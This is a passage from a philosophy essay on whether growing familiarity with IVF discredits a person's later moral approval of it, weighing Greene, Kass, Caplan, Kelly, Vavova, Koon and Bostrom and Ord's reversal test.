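The psychologist Joshua Greene has an argument that bears on whether Ruth should trust her earlier or her later reaction. Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, while the manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slower and more flexible. In a 2014 article in the journal *Ethics*, he argued roughly as follows:

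- Automatic reactions are reliable only where trial and error has shaped them, through natural selection, through culture or in a person's own life.
- Some moral problems are "unfamiliar", which for Greene means that we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of them.
- It would be a "cognitive miracle" if our moral instincts about such problems were reliably good.
- So when we face an unfamiliar problem we should rely less on automatic reactions and more on conscious reasoning.

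In 1975 IVF was about as unfamiliar in this sense as a problem can be. Our ancestors never met it, and no culture had any experience of children conceived that way. By 1995 such children had been born for seventeen years, and anyone who had followed how the families fared had some of the experience that Greene requires. His principle therefore favours a later verdict over a first reaction if the person had feedback in between. It does not favour the later verdict if she had only heard about IVF more often, since someone can hear a term ten thousand times, and so become familiar with it in the everyday sense, without ever having a chance to find out that she was wrong.

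Greene's main purpose was to discredit characteristically deontological intuitions, such as the intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. He thinks these intuitions come from the automatic system, and that for unfamiliar problems we should prefer the consequentialist judgments that come from reasoning. Among his critics, Dale asks in *Neurons and normativity* what exactly makes a problem unfamiliar, and Sackris and Dale argue that we have no clear grounds for preferring one cognitive system to the other as a source of moral knowledge. One can reject Greene's conclusions about consequentialism and still accept that reactions need feedback to be reliable.

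The vagueness of "unfamiliar" matters for IVF. Someone could describe it as an unprecedented way of making human beings or as another treatment that helps a couple have a child, and people have plenty of experience with medical treatments and with children. Ruth's first reaction looks less reliable under the first description than under the second. "Adequate" experience is also hard to define. Seventeen years seems long enough to learn whether the babies are healthy, but not whether the technique will change how people think about parenthood.

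Kumar and May cite the philosopher Peter Railton, who is more optimistic about automatic reactions. Railton holds that moral intuition can express "implicit knowledge that cannot readily be brought to mind or articulated". One of his examples is a story psychologists use in which Julie and Mark, adult siblings, have sex once, use protection and come to no harm. Most people say this is wrong but struggle to explain why. Greene attributes this reaction to an inflexible aversion to incest. Railton thinks it plausibly tracks the harm that incest regularly does, which Julie and Mark avoided only by luck.

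If Railton is right, a person can learn from experience without being able to report what she learned. Ruth's failure to name a reason would then not indicate whether her approval came from such learning or from unease that had merely faded, because she could be unable to name a reason in either case.

### Feedback about harm and feedback about rights

Experience corrects a moral judgment only if it reveals mistakes. A sick child is a sign that a fertility treatment does harm, but if destroying an embryo violates its rights, nothing Ruth could observe would show this. The same applies to the objection that IVF violates children's dignity by treating them as products. Someone may therefore get decades of good feedback about harm and none about rights or dignity.

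The Bayesian example can conceal this problem. Suppose you start with a probability of 0.5 that IVF is permissible, 0.25 that it is wrong because it harms children, and 0.25 that it is wrong because it destroys embryos. People with feedback approve at a rate of 0.8 if IVF is permissible. They never approve if it harms children, because they would notice the harm. If it is wrong because it destroys embryos, they still approve at a rate of 0.8, because they would notice nothing. Their average rate of approval if IVF is wrong is therefore 0.4, the same as before, so learning that such a person approves again raises the probability that IVF is permissible to 0.67. But it also raises the probability that IVF is wrong because it destroys embryos from 0.25 to 0.33. The approval is evidence that IVF doesn't harm children, but it doesn't help you decide between the two remaining possibilities.

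Slavery is a historical case of the same kind. Kumar and May suggest that intuitions about autonomy and self-respect arguably identify what is wrong with it, regardless of its effects on overall welfare. Slaveholders had long experience of slavery and much feedback about crops and profits, none of which showed them that owning people was wrong. Enslaved people also gave them evidence of that wrong by protesting, fleeing and revolting, but most slaveholders ignored it or explained it away. So there can be feedback about rights when the people whose rights are at stake can object and others listen. Adults who were conceived with donated eggs or sperm can say whether they feel wronged by not knowing a genetic parent. Embryos and people not yet born can't give such evidence.

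A consequentialist will reply that nothing is missing, because if only welfare matters, then feedback about welfare is the only moral feedback there could be. Whether experience tracks the moral truth therefore depends partly on what that truth is. Kumar and May accept that every debunking argument in ethics has a normative premise, and they require it to be more plausible than the belief under attack. A critic who says that Ruth's feedback was irrelevant is assuming that IVF might be wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare. Many people believe this, but if Ruth rejects it, the critic has to defend it as a moral claim without relying on facts about her life.

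### From "off-track" to "unjustified"

Even if bare exposure is an off-track process, a debunker needs a general principle to get from there to the conclusion that Ruth's belief is unjustified. Philosophers disagree about which one is correct. Four candidates each describe something that, if a person learns it about her belief that p, removes her justification:

- Insensitivity: she would have believed p even if p had been false.
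- Explanatory disconnection: no fact that helps to explain her belief is suitably related to p.
- Independent reason to think oneself mistaken: she has good reason to think that p is false, and this reason does not rely on p or on her grounds for p.
- Calibration: on balance, the evidence independent of her judgment suggests that the process behind it is unreliable.

Insensitivity is the closest to Kahane's definition of "off-track". If Ruth came to approve of IVF through bare exposure, she would have approved of it even if it had been wrong, so she loses her justification. If she had feedback, she keeps her justification as long as the most realistic way for IVF to have been wrong is that it made children ill. But if the only doubt concerns the moral status of embryos, and that status is a necessary truth, the principle has the same difficulty as it does with Fred's belief in Fermat's Last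 Theorem. Bourget and Mendelovici's test avoids this difficulty by using the probabilities that a person should assign given what she knows.

The second principle comes from Korman and Locke, who have proposed more than one version. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, they target the reply that someone can resist debunking without claiming that moral facts explain her moral beliefs or that her beliefs explain the facts. The version that Bourget and Mendelovici attribute to Korman and Locke's earlier work counts a fact as suitably related to p if it belongs to the same domain as p, so it matters where a domain ends. The twins' health can't help Ruth if the moral domain contains only facts about right and wrong, but it may count if the domain also contains the facts that make things right or wrong. Killoren argues in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*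 (2021) that a narrow reading of their principle has serious problems, while a wide reading fails to support their case against nonnaturalists, who hold that moral facts are not part of the natural world.

Korman and Locke's later version, again as Bourget and Mendelovici state it, does not refer to domains. A person's belief that p loses its justification if she learns that there is no fact that (a) helps explain her belief, (b) she takes as a reason for p, and (c) really supports p. Suppose Sonya is in a lit room and believes the overhead lights are on because a switch labelled "lights" is in the "on" position. Then she learns that the switch controls a different room. If her lights are on, that fact helps explain her belief, since she needed light to see the switch, but it does not meet condition (b) because she never took it as a reason.

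Ruth fails this test after bare exposure, because the frequency of news stories explains her approval but does not support it, and she would not offer it as a reason. With feedback, the twins' health explains and supports her approval, at least in part. But she can't name any reason for her approval, so she may not meet condition (b) unless a person can treat something as a reason without knowing it. If Railton is right about implicit knowledge, Korman and Locke should probably accept that this is possible.

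Bourget and Mendelovici object to all such principles with the case of Gabby. When she was a child, a random cosmic event made her believe that ripe Gala apples are red, and fixed the belief so firmly that no experience could strengthen or weaken it. She later saw many red Gala apples, and then learned of the cosmic event. Nothing that explains her belief has any bearing on the colour of apples, but they say the belief remains in good standing because she has seen the apples.

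Ruth would be in Gabby's position if she had read the studies of IVF children but approved only out of familiarity. On Bourget and Mendelovici's account, she may keep her belief if the studies are good, even though she would have approved whatever they found. But debunking arguments concern what Kumar and May call "doxastic" justification, which depends on the reasons a person actually bases her belief on. Gabby's case gives no decisive reason to think that a belief is justified in this sense if no evidence could have changed it.

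The third principle comes from Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*. She contrasts it with a stricter rule, on which you must give up a belief unless you have good independent reason to think it true. The stricter rule would undermine nearly all our beliefs. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on some of them, so we would have to give up our beliefs about the physical world, including any scientific findings that a debunker wants to use. Vavova compares the stricter rule to presuming a belief guilty until proven innocent. She favours presuming it innocent until proven guilty, which puts the burden of proof on the debunker.

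Under Vavova's principle, Ruth's critic has to give her reason to think she went wrong, and she need not prove that her twenty years with IVF were a good education. Strictly speaking, an off-track process provides no evidence that its results are false, and in the first Bayesian calculation the probability that IVF is permissible stays at 0.5. But Ruth cannot comfortably hold a belief that has a 50% chance of being false. Vavova accepts that learning of an off-track influence gives a person some reason to doubt her belief, and adds that such reasons vary in strength, so a small influence calls for a small revision.

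Vavova also argues that debunking arguments tend to be weaker the more beliefs they target. If a critic questions all of Ruth's moral beliefs, she has nothing left by which to judge whether she is likely to be mistaken. But if the critic questions only her view of IVF, she can still use her firm opinions about harm, consent and the treatment of children to examine how familiarity has affected her. This makes the argument about habituated verdicts more promising than the evolutionary arguments that Vavova rejects.

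In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) defends the calibration principle. He applies it to beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't, but notes that philosophers usually state it in terms of degrees of confidence. In that form, Ruth's confidence in her judgment should match how reliable she would expect it to be, setting aside the judgment itself. With the rates from the Bayesian example, and equal numbers of permissible and wrong practices, approvals based on bare exposure are correct half the time and approvals based on feedback two thirds of the time. Ruth's confidence should therefore be 0.5 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, unless she has other evidence.

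Koon uses the story of Alex to explain why Ruth must set her own judgment aside. A colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field and concludes that he can't be hallucinating, because the geese are there. Ruth would make the same mistake if she argued that familiarity must have improved her judgment because it led her to see that IVF is permissible. Koon calls this independence requirement the least secure part of his argument, because some rival theories of evidence do without it.

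Koon, unlike Vavova, thinks someone can discover that a process is unreliable while knowing nothing about its subject. In his example, Pete receives a device that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields", which he has never heard of, and then learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome. Pete should stop trusting it, even though he has no idea what such a field would be like, because things made or selected for one function are useless for most others. A critic might say the same about habituation, which plausibly exists to save us from reacting to things that keep turning up without consequence. But Koon allows more specific information to override this presumption. Tree bark is an unlikely cure for a headache until you learn that it comes from a willow and contains salicin, a relative of aspirin. Anyone who knows what Ruth saw of IVF children has such specific information and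 need not rely on general claims about what habituation is for.

If Ruth's approval comes from exposure alone, all four principles count against it, although the insensitivity principle has trouble with necessary truths. The principles differ more when she has had feedback she can't articulate, or when she has good evidence that isn't part of why she still holds her belief.

### Kumar and May's dilemma

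Kumar and May doubt that debunking arguments can discredit large classes of moral belief. In their version of the schema, a debunker must show both that a belief is mainly based on a certain process and that the process is defective. They argue that debunkers can rarely show both, because clearly defective processes usually have little influence on the belief, and those with a large influence are usually not clearly defective.

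They illustrate the first problem with framing effects, in which morally irrelevant features such as the order of questions change people's answers. But according to a meta-analysis they cite, about 80% of the moral intuitions tested for framing effects stayed the same, even leaving out studies that found no effect. Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, makes moral judgments only slightly harsher, and another meta-analysis found no significant effect after correcting for publication bias. Evolution illustrates the second problem. It has deeply shaped our moral concerns, but those concerns include fairness, loyalty and the avoidance of harm, which are relevant to morality.

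Familiarity fits this pattern closely. If it means bare exposure, the epistemic premise is plausible, but the repetition experiments found shifts of only one to three points out of 100. If it means everything that happens to a person who lives alongside a technology for twenty years, it could well be the main basis of her approval. But familiarity in this sense includes healthy children, grateful parents and the absence of the disasters critics predicted, so it is not obviously a defective basis for moral judgment. A debunker who uses the broad meaning to support the causal premise and the narrow meaning to support the epistemic premise is equivocating.

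The dilemma does not protect every moral judgment that comes from getting used to a technology. Kumar and May direct it at arguments about large and varied sets of beliefs, which are unlikely to have a single cause that is both powerful and defective. But a particular person may have approved of discarding embryos only because the idea stopped bothering her, and in her case exposure alone could be both powerful and defective. Kumar and May also concede that a defective but minor influence can weaken a belief's justification without destroying it.

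### Consistency reasoning

Kumar and May recommend a narrower kind of argument, which targets a pair of beliefs about similar cases. The first premise is that some difference between the cases is the main reason a person judges them differently, and the second is that this difference is morally irrelevant. It follows that at least one of her two beliefs is unjustified. Experiments suit this method because psychologists are better at finding out why people judge two cases differently than at finding every cause of a single judgment.

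In one of their examples, Frank thinks dog fighting is wrong but sees nothing wrong with factory farming. Suppose he discovers that he judges them differently only because he is familiar with dogs and not with farm animals. Familiarity is irrelevant here, so he should condemn both practices or neither. The argument doesn't determine which. If he has more independent reason to condemn dog fighting than to accept factory farming, he should change his mind about factory farming.

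Suppose Ruth approves of IVF but objects to in vitro gametogenesis, an experimental technique for making eggs or sperm from other cells, such as skin cells. If the only reason for the difference is that she is used to IVF, she can't justifiably keep both opinions. She could drop her objection to the new technique or reconsider her approval of IVF, depending on which opinion her other beliefs better support.

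Familiar technologies usually differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways too. IVF has a safety record that making eggs from skin cells lacks, and that difference is plainly relevant. Kumar and May warn that a morally relevant difference can be misdescribed as an irrelevant one. A policy that favours black applicants over white ones may seem to depend on skin colour when it really depends on a history of mistreatment, which is morally relevant. Similarly, someone who seems to prefer IVF because she is used to it may really prefer it because she knows it is safe. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving participants the same safety information about both techniques and seeing whether they still prefer the familiar one. If they do, the consistency argument applies to them, without anyone having to show that familiarity is the main basis of their approval of IVF.

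### Norms that outlive their reasons

All of this assumes that we can find the relevant causes in Ruth's own life. In *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics* (2007), a study of the arguments that recur in disputes over new technologies, Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip describe much of everyday morality as a set of routines. People follow these routines without thinking and notice them mainly when someone breaks one, when two conflict, or when existing routines can't handle a new situation. Then people argue, and the outcome can settle into a new routine. A norm may therefore begin as a reasoned solution to a problem and survive as a habit among people who have never heard the reasons.

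Something like this happened with IVF in Britain. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock spent two years on the ethics of the new techniques and reported in 1984. It recommended that a public authority license the clinics and that nobody keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than fourteen days. Parliament passed a law along these lines in 1990. If Ruth is British, she came to accept a form of IVF that other people had debated and regulated. She may have picked up her approval from colleagues and people on television, but they may have approved partly because of how that debate ended. So reasons may have shaped her verdict even though she has none to offer.

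If this is her history, her approval resembles a belief held on testimony. Most people who believe that the earth goes round the sun could not reproduce the evidence, but they are justified because their belief goes back to people who could. Ruth differs from them because she doesn't know that her approval has such a source and can't say whom she is trusting. Her ignorance could count against her on Korman and Locke's later principle. On the calibration principle, the source could help her once she learned about it.

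A reasoned origin does not always connect a habit to moral truth. The reasons may have been bad, or circumstances may have changed, as they did for the taboo on premarital sex once contraception had reduced the risk of pregnancy. A debate can also end because one side lost interest or lost a vote, and people may then get used to the result without anyone having answered the objections. Several members of the Warnock committee dissented over research on embryos. To find out whether Ruth's habit preserves a good argument, a critic would have to examine what people argued about in the 1980s and how they settled it, as well as what she remembers in 1995.

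## The symmetry objection: was the first rejection only unfamiliarity?

Suppose the debunker is right and familiarity produced Ruth's approval of IVF in 1995. A defender of IVF can reply that her disapproval in 1975 was no better founded, since she formed it on reading one newspaper article about a procedure that had not yet produced a child. In Kahane's form, the symmetry objection runs:

- Unfamiliarity explains why Ruth believed in 1975 that IVF was wrong.
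- Unfamiliarity would lead people to believe a practice wrong whether or not it was.
- So Ruth's belief of 1975 was unjustified.
- If familiarity explains her approval of 1995, the same reasoning makes that belief unjustified too, and neither verdict stands.

The repetition experiments don't show which of the two verdicts is closer to the truth. Participants judged repeated wrongdoings slightly less harshly than new ones, but this may be because familiarity made them too lenient or because novelty had made them too harsh.

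Status quo bias alone could have produced both of Ruth's opinions, because the status quo was a world without IVF in 1975 and a world with it in 1995. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines this bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with frequent cuts, who chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the unreliable group, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% wanted the reliable service.

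### Kass on repugnance

The bioethicist Leon Kass rejects the claim that unfamiliarity explains such first reactions. *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass 1998) argues for a ban on human cloning. The essay first appeared in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe.

Kass describes habituation much as a debunker would. He had opposed cloning since 1967, and he complains that films, cartoons and jokes had since "softened up" the public. People had also got used to IVF, embryo donation and surrogate pregnancy. He quotes Raskolnikov's remark in *Crime and Punishment* that "man gets used to everything". Kass thinks the fading of a reaction is no evidence in favour of the practice, and that the earlier reaction may be more trustworthy.

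Kass's argument for trusting repugnance begins with acts such as cannibalism and father-daughter incest. Hardly anyone can give an argument that matches the horror these acts provoke, but Kass doesn't think this makes the horror suspect. He holds that in the cases that matter most, repugnance expresses a "deep wisdom" that reason can't fully put into words. He counts cloning among these cases and says people recoil from it because they sense a violation of things they rightly value, not because it is strange or new. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as prima facie evidence of wrong and places the burden of argument on those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

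Kass also gives reasons, arguing that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents despotic control over who their child is. He calls any attempt to clone a human an unethical experiment on the child, given that Dolly's makers transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. A reader can weigh these reasons without feeling revulsion, so the appeal to repugnance matters most where the reasons fall short.

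He concedes that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, "though, one must add, not always for the better", which implies that the change was sometimes for the better. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, quote a later book in which he gives the example of surgery. He thinks the need to save the body justifies overcoming repugnance at cutting into it.

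Kass therefore needs a way to distinguish wise repugnance from repugnance at what is merely unfamiliar, and McConnell and Kennett can't find one in his essay. Intensity can't separate the two, because a thing can be extremely strange without being wrong, and a wrong can become familiar. The two reactions would have to feel different in kind, which McConnell and Kennett think unlikely. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the behaviour of militant suffragettes was "little short of nauseating", and his reaction presumably felt to him like recognizing a wrong.

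### Caplan's reply

In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan builds his reply on Kass's concession. He lists things that people once found repugnant but were right to accept, including vaccination, dissection, caesarean sections and interracial marriage, and concludes that repugnance is "habitually unreliable". He would discount it under four conditions: when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, when other people encourage the repugnance, and when we easily get used to the thing. He says human cloning meets all four.

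Kass could object that Caplan relies on present opinion to decide which repugnances were mistaken. If people approve of something only because they are used to it, their approval doesn't show that the earlier reaction was wrong. This objection is weak for vaccination, because we can count the lives it has saved, and for interracial marriage, which arguments from equality support. But Caplan's list of mistaken repugnances also omits the ones people have kept, such as the repugnance at cannibalism, so it can't show how often repugnance is mistaken.

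Caplan's fourth condition doesn't distinguish getting used to something through feedback from getting used to it without feedback, as the epistemic premise requires. He thinks we get used to some things quickly because we learn that they aren't as bad as we imagined. His example is IVF, where the sight of happy parents with a baby gives us feedback that our first reaction was foolish. Getting used to something without feedback doesn't show that it is less bad than we imagined, since a new worker in a slaughterhouse may stop noticing the killing without learning anything that excuses it. One of Caplan's readers used slaughterhouses to make a related point in the comments, that some repugnance grows as people learn more.

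Caplan also doubts that Kass, on meeting a clone, would tell him he should never have existed. Caplan is probably right, but people can value a person without approving of how that person came to exist, as when they love a child conceived in rape. Ruth can likewise be fond of her colleague's twins without approving of IVF. The twins' health is relevant to whether IVF harms children, but her fondness for them is not, though it could easily make her more favourable to IVF.

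Human cloning separates familiarity from experience unusually well, because people have heard a great deal about it without meeting a human clone. McConnell and Kennett cite Gallup figures on which opposition to it fell from about 90% to about 80% in fifteen years. Experience of how cloned children fare can't explain that fall. Familiarity with the idea might, but so might younger respondents or news about cloned animals. About 80% still objected despite the many films and jokes about cloning, so people don't seem to get used to everything, or at least not quickly.

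### Kelly on disgust

The philosopher Daniel Kelly has an argument against some first reactions that doesn't depend on their novelty. Kelly, in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, reasons as follows:

- If a psychological mechanism is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the intuitions and judgments it influences, we should discount those intuitions and be suspicious of the judgments.
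- Disgust is problematic in a relevant way, and we can identify the intuitions and judgments it influences.
- So we should discount those intuitions and be suspicious of the judgments.

The second premise depends on an account of how disgust evolved. Kelly holds that disgust combines two mechanisms, one that protected our ancestors from poisonous food and another that protected them from infection. Both tend towards false alarms, which makes sense because refusing a safe meal does much less harm than eating a deadly one. Disgust later acquired a social role, marking violations of norms and the boundaries between groups, but it kept its old properties, so a fear of contamination that is useful around the sick becomes an irrational worry about moral taint. What disgusts people also varies widely between cultures.

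Kelly concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgment, though something else may justify a judgment that disgust accompanies. He applies this even to an imaginary person who is disgusted by everything that is wrong and nothing else, saying that the justification comes from whatever standard we use to call her disgust accurate. His conclusion seems too strong, because if we had checked her reactions against that standard many times, her disgust at a new practice would be some evidence against it, just as a reliable thermometer's reading is evidence of a fever. Kelly's argument is better understood as resting on how unreliable disgust actually is.

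If Ruth's rejection of IVF was simply disgust, Kelly's argument discredits it. But the argument doesn't support her later approval, because losing a feeling that was no reason against IVF doesn't give her a reason in favour of it. She might reply that a practice is permissible unless there is an objection to it, and that she no longer knows of one. Her approval then relies on that default, and she should first check for objections unrelated to disgust.

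An initial aversion may also come from a frightening story rather than from disgust or unfamiliarity. Roache and Clarke point out in *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance*, which is about human enhancement, that people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* comes to mind more easily than any story in which enhancement turns out well. The novel opens in a factory that grows human embryos in bottles, so it could have influenced Ruth's view of IVF in 1975 too. If it did, she rejected IVF because of a story she knew well, and the symmetry objection is wrong to blame unfamiliarity. Her belief might still be unjustified, since a novel is poor evidence about a medical procedure.

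### Real features and mere novelty

Getting used to something can make a person's impressions less accurate or more accurate. Someone who enters a kitchen with a gas leak smells the gas but stops noticing it after a while, even though it is still there, so the first impression was the accurate one. Someone with new glasses may find that the floor seems to slope, but a week later it looks level, and this time the later impression is accurate. Ruth's first reaction to IVF deserves more trust than her later approval if it was like smelling the gas, and less if it was like seeing the floor slope. The two verdicts are equally unreliable only if neither comparison fits.

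There is some reason to think that novelty alone didn't cause her reaction. Most new technologies provoke no moral aversion. Few people thought microwave ovens were wrong, for example. So initial aversion is selective, whereas exposure alone seems to soften judgment of whatever people are exposed to. Suppose people recoil from 60% of new technologies that are wrong and 30% of those that are permissible. Learning that people recoil from a technology would then raise the probability that it is wrong from, say, 0.5 to 0.67. But a reaction can be selective without being accurate. If Kelly is right about false alarms, people may recoil from whatever involves blood, sex or embryos, equally often whether it is permissible or wrong. The probability would then stay at 0.5.

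Several kinds of evidence could help to tell a response to a real feature from a response to novelty:

- Researchers could describe two invented fertility treatments that are equally strange, only one of which discards embryos. If people dislike both equally, the discarding of embryos isn't what bothers them.
- They could remind people who have long accepted IVF of what happens to spare embryos. If the old objection comes back, these people had stopped noticing something that still matters to them.
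- They could give people more detailed information. Aversion to novelty should weaken with almost any further contact, while aversion to a real feature should persist or grow as people learn more about that feature.
- They could ask people for whom the practice was never new. Someone who grew up with IVF and objects to discarding embryos isn't reacting to its novelty.

The 2024 Gallup poll resembles the second of these tests, since far more people accepted IVF than accepted destroying leftover frozen embryos. Some respondents may not have had the embryos in mind when they approved of IVF. Others may think that IVF is permissible and destroying embryos is not, and the poll can't separate the two groups. None of these tests could show that a feature is morally important. If Ruth's aversion were a response to the loss of embryos, she would still have to decide whether that loss matters.

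### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed their tests to detect status quo bias in debates about enhancing human intelligence. The simple version has four steps:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average intelligence, that people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether changing the same quantity in the opposite direction would also have bad consequences overall.
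3. If they say yes, ask them to explain why the present level can't be improved on.
4. If they can't, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord reason that very few of the levels a quantity could have are better than the levels on either side, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one of them. They consider four ways of meeting the burden: evolution may have set the quantity at a good level, the drawbacks of the transition may outweigh its benefits, the change may be too risky, or it may benefit only people who would not otherwise exist. They argue that none of these succeeds against enhancing intelligence. They also restrict the test to consequences and leave open whether a proposal might be wrong for other reasons.

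A friend once posed a similar challenge to Kass, asking whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural and profound if humans had always reproduced that way and someone now invented sexual reproduction. Kass answers that human life could not have existed without sexual reproduction, which occurs in all the higher animals and underlies desire, courtship and family. This explains why it is no accident that humans reproduce sexually. But it concerns how a species like ours could come about, and it doesn't follow that each new member must be conceived sexually.

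Applying the test to IVF requires a quantity that could go up or down. The number of IVF births won't work for 1975, because it was already zero. The share of couples wanting a child who can have one works better. Suppose Ruth thought in 1975 that IVF would have bad consequences because it would raise this share. She would surely also have thought it bad if more couples became infertile, so she would have to explain why the existing rate of infertility was the best. But she could have avoided the challenge by saying that she was glad for more couples to have children and objected only to the method.

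The double reversal test adds a story to deal with transition costs. In Bostrom and Ord's version, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before it came. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that since the higher level is worth keeping, raising intelligence would have been good even without the poison.

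If pollution made one couple in twenty infertile, and IVF would allow the same number of couples to have children, should doctors use it? If so, and the pollution later cleared up while the clinics stayed open, more couples could have children than before. Should the clinics then close to restore the old share? Someone who says no has accepted that the higher share is better, and it is hard to see why that would depend on the pollution having happened.

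If Ruth in 1975 had refused to allow IVF even to offset the pollution, the test would have ended there, because her objection would have been to the procedure and not to a change in how many couples have children. The story also doesn't rule out habituation. By the time the pollution clears up, the people in it have lived with IVF for years, so they may be reluctant to close the clinics only because they are used to them. Readers who are used to IVF may share that reluctance without noticing why. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new, but the bias in this story would favour a technology that was no longer new.

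However, the simple test can also be applied to approval that comes from habit. Suppose Ruth, who is British, accepts her country's fourteen-day limit on keeping embryos outside the body. If she thinks limits of ten and twenty days would both have worse consequences, she should be able to explain what is special about fourteen. She might point out that around day fourteen the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. If she can say only that fourteen days seems about right, familiarity with the rule is a likely explanation for her approval.

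So the reversal tests can expose a preference for whatever exists, including a technology that has become normal, but they can't settle whether an embryo has rights. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that even within its own field the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlook a way of meeting the burden of proof.

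### Where debunking stops

Ruth has lost confidence in both verdicts, but she might rely on firmer beliefs, such as that it is bad for children to be ill. A critic can ask where those beliefs came from. Richard Joyce argues that natural selection would have led humans to make moral judgments whether or not any were true, so we have no justification for them unless we find independent support. Sharon Street presents objectivists with a dilemma. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, they would be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. An objectivist could claim instead that selection favoured people who grasped moral truths, but Street argues that this is poor science, since parents who cared for their children would have left more descendants whether or not such care was right. She responds by giving up objectivism.

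Kahane thinks that people who use debunking arguments against only some moral beliefs have no principled way to exempt the rest. Utilitarians have used evolution to discredit intuitions that conflict with their theory while keeping the belief that suffering is bad. Yet evolution explains our aversion to suffering at least as easily. Similarly, an argument from familiarity could also discredit the beliefs that stealing and cruelty are wrong, since people have heard them since childhood.

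Kelly answers that some of the mind's many mechanisms are more problematic than others. He discounts disgust because of particular defects that he tries to document, not merely because it evolved. He admits that he can't define "problematic" in general and expects each mechanism to need its own assessment. This falls short of the principle Kahane asks for. It also relies on other moral beliefs, since nobody can say that disgust gives false alarms about right and wrong without some idea of which alarms are false. But a selective debunker is entitled to such beliefs as long as the argument doesn't undermine them too.

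The complaint against Ruth's approval is that one identifiable process, growing familiarity, would have produced it whether the practice was good or bad. This doesn't apply to a belief that has survived the same process. Participants in the text-message study, for example, still condemned the acts they had read about up to sixteen times, and by a wide margin. None of this answers Joyce or Street, whose arguments would apply to Ruth's view of IVF even if she had never changed her mind. But if they are right, judgments that come from familiarity have no special defect, and the difference between Ruth's two opinions no longer matters.

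### Influence in degrees

Familiarity can influence a judgment by degrees, though calling one or both verdicts "debunked" suggests that it either ruins a judgment or leaves it alone. On the scale from the discussion of the causal premise, where anything above 50 counted as wrong, the birth of healthy children had already lowered IVF's score from 60 to 52 before familiarity lowered it to 49.

If the last 3 points were only a reaction to strangeness, they should never have counted, and 49 is the better figure. If they reflected something real that Ruth has stopped noticing, 52 is better. Choosing between her earlier and later reactions therefore changes the figure by 3 points, since the children's health counts in IVF's favour either way. If she has no idea which explanation is correct, she should be about as unsure whether IVF is permissible.

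If the children's health had taken off 20 points, the two figures would be 40 and 37, and she could approve of IVF without resolving the dispute. An act that scores 90 would still be wrong after a correction of 3 points in either direction. If confidence falls only in proportion to the influence, a small bias threatens only verdicts already close to the line. This stops the argument from familiarity spreading to cruelty and theft. It doesn't help someone who at first felt only a vague unease and whose approval is only the absence of that unease, because familiarity then accounts for the whole change. It also doesn't limit Joyce's argument, since he doesn't think natural selection merely shifted our moral beliefs by a few points.

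### When neither verdict stands

Someone in that position can suspend judgment. This fits the evidence, and Ruth loses little by doing so if she only has to answer an interviewer. But a couple deciding whether to have treatment can't wait until they have a justified opinion, and a parliament that postpones legislation has in effect chosen to keep the existing law.

She can also look for reasons that don't depend on either reaction. Good studies exist on whether IVF harms children, and her feelings in either year hardly matter to that question. There are also arguments about the moral status of embryos, but judging them may require intuitions that twenty years of IVF have already influenced. McConnell and Kennett think that emotions such as repugnance should inform deliberation but can't justify a moral judgment on their own, and their reasons apply equally to feeling at ease.

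The remaining option is to let the burden of proof decide. Kass puts the burden on those who would dismiss a widespread repugnance, but this assumes that such repugnance is evidence of wrong, which the symmetry objection disputes. So McConnell and Kennett deny that he can pass the burden to his opponents. Roache and Clarke put it on those who want a ban, because people in liberal societies expect the state to have compelling reasons, usually significant harm to others, before it stops competent adults from doing something. This rule is more defensible for legislation, but it doesn't show that what the law permits is right. Under it, Ruth could vote to keep the clinics open and still be undecided about whether she would use one.

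## Approval and its origin if moral truth depends on human attitudes

The debunking argument against Ruth relies on the claim that familiarity would have led her to approve of IVF whether or not it was permissible. That makes sense only if there is a fact about whether IVF is permissible that she could get wrong. On an attitude-dependent view, people's attitudes, usually after some correction, determine what is right or valuable. In the crudest version, IVF is permissible for Ruth as long as she doesn't disapprove of it. Familiarity can't then mislead her, because by removing her disapproval it makes IVF permissible for her. This is why Kahane thinks debunking arguments presuppose objectivism.

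Tastes seem to work in roughly this way. Many people dislike their first olive but come to enjoy olives by eating more, and nobody thinks this makes them wrong about how good olives are.

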